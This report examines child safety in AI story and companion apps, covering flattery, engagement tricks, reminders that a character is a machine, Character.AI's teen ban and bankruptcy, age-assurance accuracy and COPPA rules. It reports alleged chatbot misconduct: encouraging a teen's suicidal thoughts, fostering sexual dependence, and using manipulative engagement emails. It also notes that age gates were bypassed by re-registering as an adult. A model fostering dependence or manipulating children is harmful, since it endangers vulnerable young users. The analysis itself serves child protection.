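
### Praise and goodbyes

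KORA found that the safest apps flattered least. If that holds up, a character that agrees with everything is pleasant company but a sign of a less safe app. Parents in the American interviews had a different objection, the lack of conflict. "You're never gonna have a conflict with your AI robot," one said. Shah and Murphy-Reuter make the same point, drawing on developmental research that quarrels and misunderstandings help children learn to consider other people and make up with them.

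Another parent proposed giving the AI "healthy disagreements" with the child as practice. This is easy in a story, where the dragon can refuse to share his cave and Mia has to persuade him. The practice is limited because the dragon has no real feelings to hurt and Mia can close the app, but it is better than having the dragon praise all her ideas. When he does praise her, it can be for something she did ("You remembered the rope!") instead of how clever she is.

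Letting a child leave should be simple, but companies that rely on advertising or subscriptions make more money when she stays. Goodacre and Gibson warn toy designers against dark patterns, design tricks that push users into doing things they didn't intend, such as playing for longer. Character.AI, a site where people chat with millions of user-made characters, sent its users emails from new characters to draw them into more chats, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the site's young users.

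A talking character needs a way to end the conversation, and the end of a story can provide one. Bruno can get home, put on his pyjamas and fall asleep. If Mia says goodbye before then, he should say goodbye back, without asking "Already?" or hinting at the treasure she will miss. If his battery is running low, he should tell her to ask a grown-up for help.

### Saying that it is a machine

The argument for reminding children that a character is an AI is mainly about honesty. A child who believes that Bruno misses her is wrong about something that matters to her, and the company benefits from her mistake. Some companion chatbot laws now require reminders. A reminder can also be worded kindly. Gibson suggested that a toy might answer "I love you" by calling it sweet, explaining that it is "just a toy and a bot" and doesn't have feelings like the child's, and offering a hug. She added that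 families would have to try this before anyone knew how children would respond.

Reminders that a character is software may not do much. Children under about seven may not understand a disclaimer at all, as the previous section described, and older children mostly know already that they are talking to software, though knowing may not help them. Oh and colleagues cite media equation theory, which holds that people apply social habits to technology that communicates like a person even when they know it isn't one. If that is right, telling a thirteen-year-old what she already knows won't change her attachment. A reminder might even hurt a lonely teenager who has just confided something, because she could take "I'm only a computer program" as a rejection. This risk is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

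For younger children, reminders spoil the game. When a child handed Gabbo an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present." This was honest, but she hadn't asked for a correction, and Gabbo treated her game as a mistake. Several of the American parents wanted a character that kept to the storyline instead.

Bruno could partly solve this by saying he is an AI before and after the story, and staying in character as a bear in between unless Mia sincerely asks or brings up something from her own life. But sincerity is hard to recognise. A four-year-old who asks "Are you real?" may be talking to a ghost in the story or may actually want to know. If the software can't tell, it seems better to risk interrupting the game with a short true answer, then offer to carry on.

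Parents can also explain what an AI character is, and they can see how the child reacts. One of the ten parents interviewed planned to tell the children, "This is not a person." That works when the parent understands the product, but another parent said, "I'm not an engineer," and wasn't sure what AI was.

### When the child is upset

A child's distress is the clearest reason to leave the story. If Mia says that nobody played with her today, Bruno could say that it sounds lonely and ask whether there is a grown-up she would like to tell. He should not cheer her up with a song or recite a policy. He also shouldn't automatically name her mother or father, because in some families a parent is causing the harm.

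An app could also alert the parents. One American parent wanted to hear about any negative feelings the child expressed during play, and also about "overwhelmingly positive sentiments", which would help the parent notice attachment. Alerts suit a four-year-old, but a fifteen-year-old may stop saying she is sad if she learns that her parents get a message each time.

The worst outcomes have involved teenagers. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* mentions a lawsuit in which the family of a teenage girl who killed herself alleged that she had told a Character.AI chatbot she felt suicidal and that it had not pointed her towards help. In an earlier suit, another family alleged that a chatbot had drawn a 14-year-old boy into an emotionally dependent, sexual relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI has since settled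 several such cases.

### Replacing conversation with a branching story

Character.AI eventually stopped trying to make open-ended chat safe for minors and removed it for them. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported the decision on 29 October 2025. The company, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This implies that the conversation itself might be the problem, which a better filter would not fix. About a tenth of Character.AI's 20 million users were under 18.

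By 25 November, teens could no longer chat freely with characters on Character.ai. The company launched Stories as a replacement. A user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes a test of a ready-made story about a vampire princess working in a magical café. The story moved through fixed points, with an illustration for each part and three choices of what to do next. The reviewer found it "a bit restrictive".

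Limiting readers to set choices makes an interactive story safer than an open chat, because an editor can check every passage in advance. Suppose a story has eight decision points with three choices each. That gives 3^8 = 6,561 possible routes, but if the branches rejoin after each decision, the writers need only 8 × 3 = 24 passages to cover the consequences, and one editor could read them all in an afternoon. In a chat, a teenager can type anything at each of those eight turns, so no editor could prepare for every message.

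Fixed points also bring the plot back on course, which makes it harder for a story to drift as Grok's red panda did over a long conversation. A user who can only choose between the cellar, the roof and the front door can't steer the princess into sexual role-play or tell her a home address. The princess responds to the choice and has no opening to ask about the user's day, and the story comes to an end.

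As with closed menus, these protections weaken if a language model writes the passages as the user goes along. Letting users write their own premise also brings back some of the risks of an open prompt. Another drawback of a branching story is that a teenager who is thinking about suicide can't tell the vampire princess, so the character can't refer her to anyone who might help.

It is unclear whether the change made teenagers safer, as there seems to be no published comparison of their wellbeing, or even of their time on the site, before and after. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* calls the site's age enforcement weak and says, on anecdotal evidence, that young people still get in. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, found that some accepted limits on sexual content but experienced a total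 ban as the loss of something that helped them cope. They wanted time to adjust and alternatives. This is an argument for withdrawing chat gradually, though it doesn't show that chat was good for them.

In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told a court that Character.AI's restrictions on minors were inadequate. According to the summary of their filing in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the ban covered only users the company had correctly identified as minors, did not extend to Stories, and was voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

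A new owner was likely because the company had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, citing high costs and possible legal liabilities. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reported that advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months and that computing, which was expensive whoever was chatting, took 45% of costs. We can't conclude from these figures that the safer format ruined the business, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence about whether branching stories can make money. It also isn't evidence about whether they protect children.

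### Secrets, and what the character remembers

On 2 December 2026 Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the bidder's backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims for $20 million. Both deals still need the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

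Users' chat histories go to the buyer along with the platform, so that people can carry on where they left off. The company says that no under-18s' accounts or data will transfer, but it can exclude only the minors it knows about. More than 2.1 million American accounts listed an age under 18, and the attorneys general think the company probably recorded many other minors' data as adults', because it did not check ages adequately from 2022 through 2025. If a girl claimed to be 19 and told a character about her eating disorder, the buyer may receive that conversation. Removing her name might not protect her, since the states argue that long chats contain enough detail to identify a person anyway.

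A character should never promise to keep a secret. The promise is false if the company stores the conversation, and a small child learns from it that secrets with a friendly stranger are normal. Saying "You can tell me anything" is nearly as bad. If a child says "Don't tell Mummy", the character could answer that it doesn't keep secrets from the grown-ups who look after her, and ask whether something is worrying her. Teenagers have a stronger claim to privacy from their parents, but they too need to know that the company keeps what they type.

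Memory is useful. A child wants Bruno to remember that they left the boat at the island, and a character that forgets a mention of self-harm a few minutes later is dangerous, as the tests of Gemini Under 13 found. But memory may also strengthen a child's impression that the character is a friend. Oh and colleagues describe earlier research in which children saw toys as social beings when the toys simulated emotions, remembered information and adapted to them. Because the toys did all three, it is unclear how much memory contributed.

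A developer could separate the two kinds of memory. The app would save the plot (the island, the boat, the red scarf). When the session ended, it would delete what Mia said about her own life, except for whatever it needed to get her help. The app would sometimes sort these wrongly, because children put their own lives into their stories. But the company would still have far less personal information to lose in a breach or sell in a bankruptcy.

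## How can an app tell that a user is a child?

Bruno can treat a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old differently only if the app knows which of them is using it. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from asking for a birthday to checking a passport. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* describes a trial of more than 60 age assurance technologies from 48 suppliers. Most age assurance products check whether someone is over 13, 16 or 18. A story app may also need to tell a four-year-old from a nine-year-old, which hardly any of these products are designed to do.

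### Asking the user

The simplest method is self-declaration. The user enters a date of birth, and the app calculates their age and selects a version to match. This method needs no other data, but it doesn't check whether the date is true.

DeepSee, a company that checks the quality of advertising space, tested the age restrictions in Character.AI's Android app in 2026. According to PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising, an account with an age under 18 got a restricted version without open-ended chat. The testers then registered a new account on the same phone with an adult's birthdate and had the unrestricted version within minutes.

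An app can make it harder for children to lie about their age by remembering the first answer given on a device, and by asking for a birthday without revealing which ages it accepts. Neither helps if the child lies the first time. The error rate depends on how many children lie, which a company can't learn from its own records. Very young children may also answer wrongly without meaning to lie, since a four-year-old may not know what year she was born and may tap anything to dismiss the question.

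### Letting a parent or the phone answer

Parents know how old their children are, so a parent-managed account avoids most of these problems. The parent creates an account for the child, enters the birthday and links it to their own. The phone or tablet can then limit which apps the child installs and require the parent's approval for each one. The company holds the child's birthday and knows who the parent is, but the family doesn't have to provide a passport or a photograph of the child's face.

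This works only if the parent sets up the account and the child uses it. It also covers less than parents may expect. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on* (Redeker, 2026), a mother in Virginia describes how her daughter, then about seven, saw an advertisement for an AI friend in a marble game the mother had approved. When the girl tapped to download it, the tablet sent a request to her mother's phone, and her mother refused. The account stopped the download, but by then the advertisement had already made the girl want an AI friend to talk to.

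A phone can also pass the child's age range to the apps on it. When Mia opens a story app, the app requests her age range from the phone and receives a value such as "under 13", but not her birthday. The developer then has to act on the age range. Google had the ages of children using Gemini Under 13 but didn't adjust Gemini's answers to their ages.

The signal describes the account, which may belong to someone other than the person using the device. If Mia borrows a tablet signed in under her father's name, the app receives a signal that the user is an adult. A child who opens the same service in a web browser may bypass the signal.

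Some US states require age signals. Texas's law, SB 2420, requires app stores to determine account holders' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and tell developers which age group the user is in. A court blocked the law but later lifted its injunction, and Apple began applying the rules to new accounts in Texas on 4 June 2026, PPC Land reports. A child in Texas with an older account may not have been covered from that date.

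Utah and Louisiana passed similar app store laws in 2025. California passed one for operating systems that year, which takes effect in January 2027. Under California's law, whoever sets up a child's device enters an age or birthday, and the system gives apps an age range. Nobody has to check the entry, so the age range will be accurate only if the entry is. It should be reliable enough when a parent sets up a six-year-old's tablet, but much less so when a twelve-year-old sets up her own phone.

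### Why app-store ratings are a poor guide

Parental controls often use an app's age rating to decide whether a child can have it, so knowing the child's correct age helps little if the app's rating is wrong.

DeepSee collected the ratings of 4,346 AI character and companion apps in a study last updated in July 2026. It found that 60% had ratings that opened them to minors, meaning Teen or lower on Google Play or 12+ or lower on Apple's App Store. More than a third of the Apple listings, 1,058 apps, had the lowest rating, 4+, including one called "AI Boyfriend Chat - Husby".

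The two stores often rated the same app differently. Of the 306 apps that DeepSee found in both, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple, while only four were open to minors on Apple's store but not on Google Play. Character.AI was one of the 106, so a parent who relied on ratings would have reached opposite conclusions on an Android phone and an iPhone.

On the App Store, 132 apps moved to a lower age rating and 120 to a higher one, and 57 dropped from 17+ to 4+. DeepSee argues that developers answer the rating questionnaire in their own interests. Apple has added questions to its form, including one about social media features that developers have had to answer since September 2026, but PPC Land points out that longer forms don't verify the answers.

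DeepSee has a commercial reason to call this market risky. It also judged most of the apps by their store listings, so some of the low age ratings may be fair. Apple did better with popular apps. Those rated 17+ made up about half of its listings but received 81% of user reviews and star ratings. None of these figures describe story apps, but developers of story apps fill in the same questionnaire.

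### Guessing from behaviour

Age estimation means guessing an age range from a face, a voice or behaviour, without documents. ChatGPT relies on behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software considers the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It also considers the age the user states, but can overrule it.

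Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved accounts that appear to belong to someone under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens. The user gets a message explaining how to prove they are 18 or older with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Predictions can change, so the company may move an account that it has treated as an adult's for months. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it chooses the safer version when it isn't confident of someone's age.

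In its explanations, OpenAI admits that the system makes mistakes but gives no error rates. The best available figure is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. The rate may have improved since then.

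Adults have also complained about being mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and resented having to provide more personal details to leave it. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's behaviour-based system had caused similar problems. Neither report gives the proportion of adults misclassified.

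Parents can't always correct a mistake either. If ChatGPT starts treating a teenager as an adult, only the teenager can complete the age check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A fifteen-year-old who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so.

This system does even less for younger children. According to its launch announcement, ChatGPT for Teens is for users who give an age from 13 to 17 and users the software takes to be under 18. The announcement includes nothing for children under 13. An eight-year-old correctly identified as a minor would presumably get a version designed for teenagers.

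Behaviour is also a weak clue in a story app. A father who asks for a bear story at 7:30 p.m. looks much like a daughter who asks for one at the same time. A new account has no past behaviour to judge.

### What happens when a company moves the threshold

Like a content filter, an estimation system typically gives each account a score, and the company sets the threshold for treating the user as a child. Suppose a service has a million accounts and children hold 100,000 of them. Its test finds 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

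children found = 0.90 × 100,000 = 90,000

children missed = 100,000 − 90,000 = 10,000

adults flagged = 0.05 × 900,000 = 45,000

The test flags 135,000 accounts, and a third of them belong to adults. Adults outnumber children nine to one, so they account for many of the mistakes, as good pages did with the filter that mostly blocked them.

The company can flag fewer adults by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more children. Lowering it does the reverse. Here is how the numbers might change, assuming that the scores of children and adults each follow a bell curve:

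| Threshold | Children found | Children missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73,000 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Low | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Lowering the threshold finds more children but flags a growing number of adults for each one. Going from the high threshold to the middle one finds 17,000 more children and flags 36,000 more adults, or about two adults per additional child. Going from the middle to the low one finds only 7,000 more children and flags another 90,000 adults, or about 13 per additional child.

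Wrongly flagging 13 adults to protect one more child may be acceptable if those adults only get a gentler story. It probably isn't if each of them has to send in a passport or lose the account.

The proportion of users who are children matters too. Most accounts on a story app for parents belong to parents. If children held only 10,000 of the million accounts, the middle threshold would find 9,000 of them and flag 49,500 adults, so about 85% of those flagged would be adults. The test would be no worse than before, but a company that published only its 90% success rate at finding children would tell readers little about how many adults it inconvenienced.

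### Guessing from a face

Face-based estimation starts with a selfie. Many systems check that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. A model trained on pictures of people whose ages are known then estimates the user's age, and the app compares the estimate with its age threshold. Most suppliers in the Australian trial said they didn't keep the pictures, and some process them entirely on the user's device. Checks in the trial typically took 40 seconds or less.

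The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = average of |estimated age − true age|

If age-estimation software guesses 12 for a ten-year-old and 12 for a fourteen-year-old, it is out by two years each time, so its mean absolute error is two years. That error hardly matters for a forty-year-old, but it can mean an eleven-year-old is taken for a teenager. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that the average also doesn't show how often the software greatly overestimates a child's age.

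An evaluation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software from many developers that estimates age from photographs, using millions of official images. In results updated to August 2025, one of the more accurate programs was out by 2.0 to 2.6 years on average for people aged 18 to 24, depending on the kind of photograph. Another was out by 2.8 years on police mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Accuracy also varied with sex, age and region of birth, and no program was best for everyone.

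Age estimation software is improving. One NIST test, Challenge 25, measures how often software estimates that someone under 18 is over 25. The lowest error rate was 4.7% in the first round in May 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Two years later it had fallen to 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But the test allows a margin of at least seven years, and an app with a cutoff of 13 can't use a margin that wide.

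The best evidence on younger children comes from the Australian trial. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) combines results from seven suppliers, whose software had to decide whether each person was at least 13:

| True age | Tests | Software accepted the person as 13 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 | 45% |
| 11 | 226 | 47% |
| 12 | 1,315 | 63% |
| 13 | 1,485 | 76% |
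| 14 | 1,596 | 90% |
| 15 | 453 | 94% |
| 16 | 923 | 99% |

The software accepted nearly half of the ten-year-olds and rejected nearly a quarter of the thirteen-year-olds. It also accepted 63% of the twelve-year-olds. Software that was as likely to guess too high as too low would have accepted fewer than half of them, since they are all under 13, so this result suggests that the software tends to overestimate the age of twelve-year-olds.

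The same report's results contradict its claim that a 13+ check reliably rejects children aged 11 and 12. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* says the digital rights group had already complained that the evidence contradicted claims in the trial's preliminary report. The group's chair had resigned from the trial's advisory board over concerns about that preliminary report.

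Suppliers add a buffer to allow for uncertainty. A service for adults might accept anyone who looks 21 or over, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and ask those in between for other proof. For a 13+ service, the Age Check Certification Scheme suggests accepting only people who look at least 16.

The trial's results for a 16+ check show roughly what such a buffer would do. Software from six suppliers still accepted 25% of the under-13s and refused 62% of the thirteen-year-olds. These figures make the technology look better than it is, because they exclude two other suppliers that did consistently badly. A buffer therefore reduces one error and increases the other, just as moving a threshold does. It also sends most thirteen-year-olds to a second check, which they may not have the documents to pass.

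NIST's results for children look better. In October 2024, software from the British company Yoti wrongly placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in the 13-to-16 group, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. But it correctly placed only 57% of 13-to-16-year-olds in that group. NIST also included eight- and nine-year-olds, who are easier to tell from teenagers, and used existing photographs instead of having children hold up a phone. Neither set of results covers children aged three to seven, the main audience for picture books, although a face should be a better clue at that age.

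A face check also covers only the person in front of the camera at that moment. If a child gets her father to face the camera during registration, the app may estimate his age accurately but will have no information about hers.

### Checking a document

To check a document, the app or an outside company asks for a photograph of it, reads the date of birth, and looks for signs of forgery. It may also compare the face on the document with a live selfie, which makes it harder for a child to use a parent's document. Persona, which does this for OpenAI, deletes the document and selfie within seven days and gives OpenAI only the age information.

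A genuine identity document shows age more precisely than any estimate, but most children under 13 have very few such documents. OpenAI's examples include driver's licences, work permits and passports. A young child is most likely to have a passport, but many don't have one.

Documents are therefore better at proving that someone is an adult than at finding children. A user who doesn't produce one might be a child, or an adult without a passport, or an adult who doesn't care to send a passport to a story app. There are also few good reasons for a company to hold a six-year-old's passport details in order to write about a bear, even briefly. (The US Federal Trade Commission has a separate position on data that companies collect for age checks.)

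### When the account belongs to a parent

All these methods are meant to establish the age of the person using the account. With many story apps, that person is a parent and the child is only listening.

Meta's story app, StoryKit, is limited to adults, but its stories go to children. Even if Meta checked every user's passport and never made a mistake, the age limit would give the app no information about whether the listener is three or eleven.

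Accurate age checks could make a general assistant less safe for children who use a parent's account. Once a father has proved his age to OpenAI, the company removes any teenage protections from his account and stops predicting his age. If Mia then uses his phone every evening to ask for stories, OpenAI will no longer switch the account to the safer version because of her behaviour.

Adult-only terms are also convenient for a company, which can advertise bedtime stories and act as if banning child users were enough. Grok similarly offered "Kids Story Time" although its terms excluded children under 13. An app's content policy and safeguards should suit the person who will hear the story, regardless of who may hold an account.

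An app can ask the parent how old the child is. A parent choosing a bedtime story has little reason to lie, and the app needs only an age range, not a name or birthday. The developer then has to pass the answer to the filters and the language model, since models did much better in the KIDBench tests when they had the child's age. If children of four and nine are listening together, the app can use the younger child's age for frightening content and behavior that is easy to copy.

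This still fails when a child picks up the phone and makes a request alone. An app for parents needs a way to detect such requests or limit the harm they can do.

### Parental gates

A parental gate is a task such as solving 7 × 8, following a written instruction or swiping in a particular way. Apple requires one before purchases and outside links. The gate collects no personal information and takes a parent a few seconds.

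Gates of this kind test skill rather than age. A multiplication problem will stop most four-year-olds, but many ten-year-olds can solve it. A written instruction stops a child who can't read, unless someone reads it to her, and a child can copy a swipe after watching it a few times. There seem to be no published figures on how many children of each age get through.

A parental gate is still useful in an app for very young children if it guards the right features. A story app could put one in front of free typing, photo uploads and the settings, and leave finished stories open to the child. A password or the parent's fingerprint would be stronger than an arithmetic problem, as long as the child doesn't know the password. But if a parent passes the gate and then hands over the phone, the child can use everything behind it.

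### Making the child-safe version the default

A developer could also assume that every listener is a child. Everyone would get the child-safe version, and only someone who wanted other content would have to prove their age. A child who lied, borrowed a phone or got past a face check would gain nothing, and most users would not have to hand over a selfie or an identity document.

For an app that makes only children's stories, this has almost no downside. Adults don't need gore in a children's story, and there is no adult version to unlock. The 45,000 wrongly flagged adults in the example above would be no worse off, because they would get the same stories as everyone else.

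A general assistant is a harder case because adults have good reasons to ask about medicines, crime or sex. A strict default would send many of them to a document check, and adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teenage version objected to that loss of privacy. OpenAI compromises by using the safer version only when its age estimate is uncertain or points to someone under 18. McCloskey (2026), in *There's only one way to make AI safe for kids*, points out that ChatGPT's age check has no legal force behind it, so OpenAI decides for itself how cautious to be. An assistant could also switch to child-safe rules whenever anybody asks for a children's story, whatever the age on the account. That would protect Mia when she uses her father's phone, without restricting what he asks about later.

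Defaulting to a safer version only helps if that version is safe. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teenage version. The teenage version refused explicit sexual role-play, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, the parent got no alert. A better age check would not have changed these results, because OpenAI's system already classed these users as teenagers.

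One default can't suit every child. If a developer made every story suitable for a four-year-old, a fourteen-year-old would soon leave, perhaps for an app with fewer safeguards. A sensible default is safe for the youngest likely listener and lets a parent choose an older age range. If the parent never changes the setting, at worst a nine-year-old will find the story babyish.

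## What does COPPA require when a child makes a story?

US privacy law requires an app aimed mainly at children to treat every user as a child, while a general assistant can choose whether to do so. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, gives parents control over the personal information that commercial websites and apps collect from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rule. In April 2025, it published its first major changes to the rule in twelve years (FTC, 2025). Operators, the companies that run these services, had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

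### Which apps the law covers

COPPA applies to services directed to children under 13 and to any other service whose operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, pictures, music and language, any cartoon characters or child celebrities, and the advertising. It also considers who uses the service and whom the operator intended to reach. The 2025 changes list marketing plans, statements to customers or other businesses, reviews, and the ages of people who use similar services as examples of such evidence. No single factor is decisive, and content suitable for children isn't enough by itself, so ChatGPT doesn't become a children's service just because it can write children's stories. But part of a service can be directed to children, so a children's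 story mode inside an adult chatbot might be covered.

The FTC uses the term "mixed audience" for services that are directed to children but don't have them as their main audience. No fixed percentage of child users determines whether children are the main audience. Mixed-audience services may ask users' ages and apply COPPA only to those under 13, but they must ask before collecting almost any other personal information. The question must be neutral. For example, a form can't start with an adult's birth year filled in or encourage children to lie.

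General-audience services do not have to investigate their users' ages, but once an operator knows that a particular user is 11, it must follow the rule for that user.

### Asking the parent first

Suppose six-year-old Mia opens a story app aimed at children, which sends her requests to another company's language model. Before the app collects personal information from her, COPPA generally requires the operator to notify a parent and get verifiable parental consent. The operator must get this consent by a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person giving it is the child's parent. It can collect a name and contact details to request consent, but it has to delete them if no consent arrives within a reasonable time.

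The notice has to explain what the app will collect from Mia, how the operator will use it, and which third parties will receive it and why. The operator can name the third parties or describe them by category in this notice, but the FTC requires both names and categories in the longer privacy notice on the app itself.

A parent can give consent by signing a form, using a payment card, speaking to trained staff by phone or video, or answering questions that a 12-year-old in the household couldn't answer. The operator can also match the parent's photo ID to a selfie if a trained person confirms the match. Since the 2025 changes, a card check no longer has to involve a charge.

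In a lighter method, the parent replies to an email or text message and the operator then confirms the consent, for example with a second message. Because a child could easily reply in the parent's place, only operators that don't disclose the child's information to others can use this method.

Even with a parent's consent, an operator can't make an activity depend on a child giving more information than is reasonably necessary. An app that writes stories without pictures therefore shouldn't require a photograph before a child can start.

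### A name, a voice, a photograph and a drawing

This is how the rule seems to apply to the things Mia might supply:

| What Mia supplies | Personal information? | Parental consent needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Her first and last name | Yes | Yes |
| "Mia", with nothing else to identify her | No | No |
| "Mia", stored with a device identifier | Yes | Yes |
| A spoken request | Yes | Not if the app uses the recording only to answer her and deletes it immediately |
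| A photograph of her face | Yes | Yes |
| A drawing of a dragon | Probably not on its own | Probably not |
| A drawing of her family with their names, stored with a device identifier | Yes | Yes |

The rule's list of personal information includes a first and last name together, but not a first name alone. It also includes anything about a child or her parents that the operator collects from the child and combines with another item on the list, such as a device number or an IP address. Apps routinely record these, so most of what Mia types about herself will count as personal information, including the fact that her gran has died.

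The operator of a closed-menu app doesn't need parental consent if the app collects only a device identifier and uses it only for purposes such as keeping the app working or personalising content. The operator must still explain in its privacy notice how it uses the identifier.

A recording of a child's voice is personal information, but the FTC lets an operator collect one without parental consent if the operator uses it only to respond to the child's specific request. The operator must not collect other personal information with the recording or disclose it, and must delete it immediately after responding. An app that keeps children's recordings to improve its speech software doesn't qualify for this exception.

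Nor does an app that makes a voiceprint to recognise her next time. Voiceprints, faceprints and facial templates are biometric identifiers, which the 2025 changes added to the list of personal information. They count if anyone could use them to recognise a person automatically, even if the operator doesn't use them that way. The FTC had also proposed covering all data derived from a child's voice, face or way of walking, but dropped that proposal because some of that data can't identify anyone.

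**Photographs.** There is no similar exception for pictures. kidSAFE, an FTC-approved programme that checks companies' compliance with COPPA, asked for one. Its example was a child who uploads a photo of her face to get a cartoon version, with the operator then deleting the photo. The FTC said it didn't have enough evidence to support a wider exception. A story app that puts a child into its pictures does very nearly the same thing as the app in kidSAFE's example, so it needs consent even if the photo stays on its servers for a few seconds.

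COPPA treats a cartoon made from a child's photo differently from the photo itself. The FTC considered counting every avatar made from a child's image as personal information, but decided it lacked evidence that avatars identify people. An avatar does count if the operator collects it from a child and combines it with another identifier. It is less clear whether a cartoon counts when the app makes it, since the child supplied only the photo.

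COPPA doesn't list drawings as personal information, but a child may write her name and school on a drawing or appear in the photograph she takes of it. The operator can't know this in advance, so the safest course is to get a parent's consent before accepting any upload.

### The company behind the model

Mia's request now goes to the company whose model will write the story. Before sending it, the app's operator must take reasonable steps to determine that this company can keep her information secure, and get written assurance that it will. According to the FTC, the assurance can be a contract, an email or the company's standard terms.

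Whether the operator needs a second consent depends largely on what the model company does with the information. Parents must be able to let an app collect information without also letting it share that information with third parties, and the operator must now get separate consent for sharing. The exception is a disclosure integral to the service, meaning one needed to provide what the customer asked for. Sending Mia's request to the model that will write her story seems to qualify.

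The model company might not count as a third party, because the rule excludes companies that only support a service's internal operations. But the rule's list of those operations doesn't mention writing stories. If the model company is a third party, the operator is disclosing information and can't use the lighter email or text method of getting parental consent, even though the disclosure is integral to the service.

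The FTC is clearer about training. In the Federal Register, the government's official journal, it says that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are "not integral" to a service. The operator therefore can't pass Mia's requests to the model company for training just because her father agreed to let her make stories. He has to agree to that separately, through a clear action. A misleading or coercive consent screen doesn't count, and the operator can't shut Mia out of the app if he refuses.

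The second consent applies to disclosure to *other* companies. A company that trains its own model on data from its app doesn't appear to need it. The company would have to describe the training in its notice and get ordinary consent, but the parent might then have to accept training or do without the app. So parents may have a clearer right to refuse training when a small developer uses someone else's model than when a large company uses its own.

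The app's operator is liable if another company collects children's information through the app, but that company is directly liable only if it has actual knowledge. In discussing advertising, the FTC says a company has this knowledge when it receives a signal marking a user as a child. If the same reasoning applies to language models, an app that tells the model Mia is six may give the model's provider actual knowledge. Developers still have good reason to include her age, since models gave much better answers in tests when they had it.

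The operator has to delete Mia's information once it no longer reasonably needs it for the purposes it was collected for. Its privacy notice has to include a written policy that states those purposes, the business reasons for keeping the information, and a timetable for deleting it. Companies asked the FTC to let them keep some things indefinitely, such as game scores, children's own creations and content bought with a lifetime subscription, but the FTC refused. A story app can keep a personalised book for a stated period after Mia last uses it, but it can't promise to keep her personal information for ever. Her father can also ask to see the information, have it deleted, and refuse to let the operator collect more.

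The operator also needs a written security programme. The operator must put someone in charge of it, assess the risks at least once a year, and test its safeguards. The requirements vary with the size of the business and the sensitivity of the data. kidSAFE warned that the cost could ruin some small companies or lead them to ignore the fact that children use their services. The FTC replied that kidSAFE had offered no evidence for this and that the rule was flexible enough. A one-person business would still have a lot of paperwork to do before accepting a child's photo.

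### If the parent uploads the photograph

If Mia's father uploaded the same photo, COPPA might not apply, because the law governs personal information collected *from a child*. The FTC says, for example, that an operator who learns a user's age from a reliable outside platform instead of from the child hasn't collected personal information under the rule. By the same logic, a photo that an adult uploads from their own account falls outside the rule even when it shows a child. This is an inference from the rule's wording, not an FTC decision about family photos.

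COPPA's protections still depend on the type of app. An app aimed mainly at children has to treat all its users as children, so a father who uploads a photo there should get them. He probably won't get them from a tool for adults. If Meta's StoryKit, which is limited to adults, is not directed to children, COPPA gives him no right to have Mia's photo deleted and no separate choice about AI training, even though her face is just as recognisable as if she had uploaded the photo herself.

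An adults-only rule in the terms of service doesn't settle whether an app is directed to children. The FTC would also look at the app's marketing, its characters and who actually uses it. A company that advertises to parents and has parents as its users would have a strong argument that its app isn't directed to children, because the child only listens. If that argument holds and the child later types a request herself, COPPA applies only if the company knows that a child under 13 is using the app.

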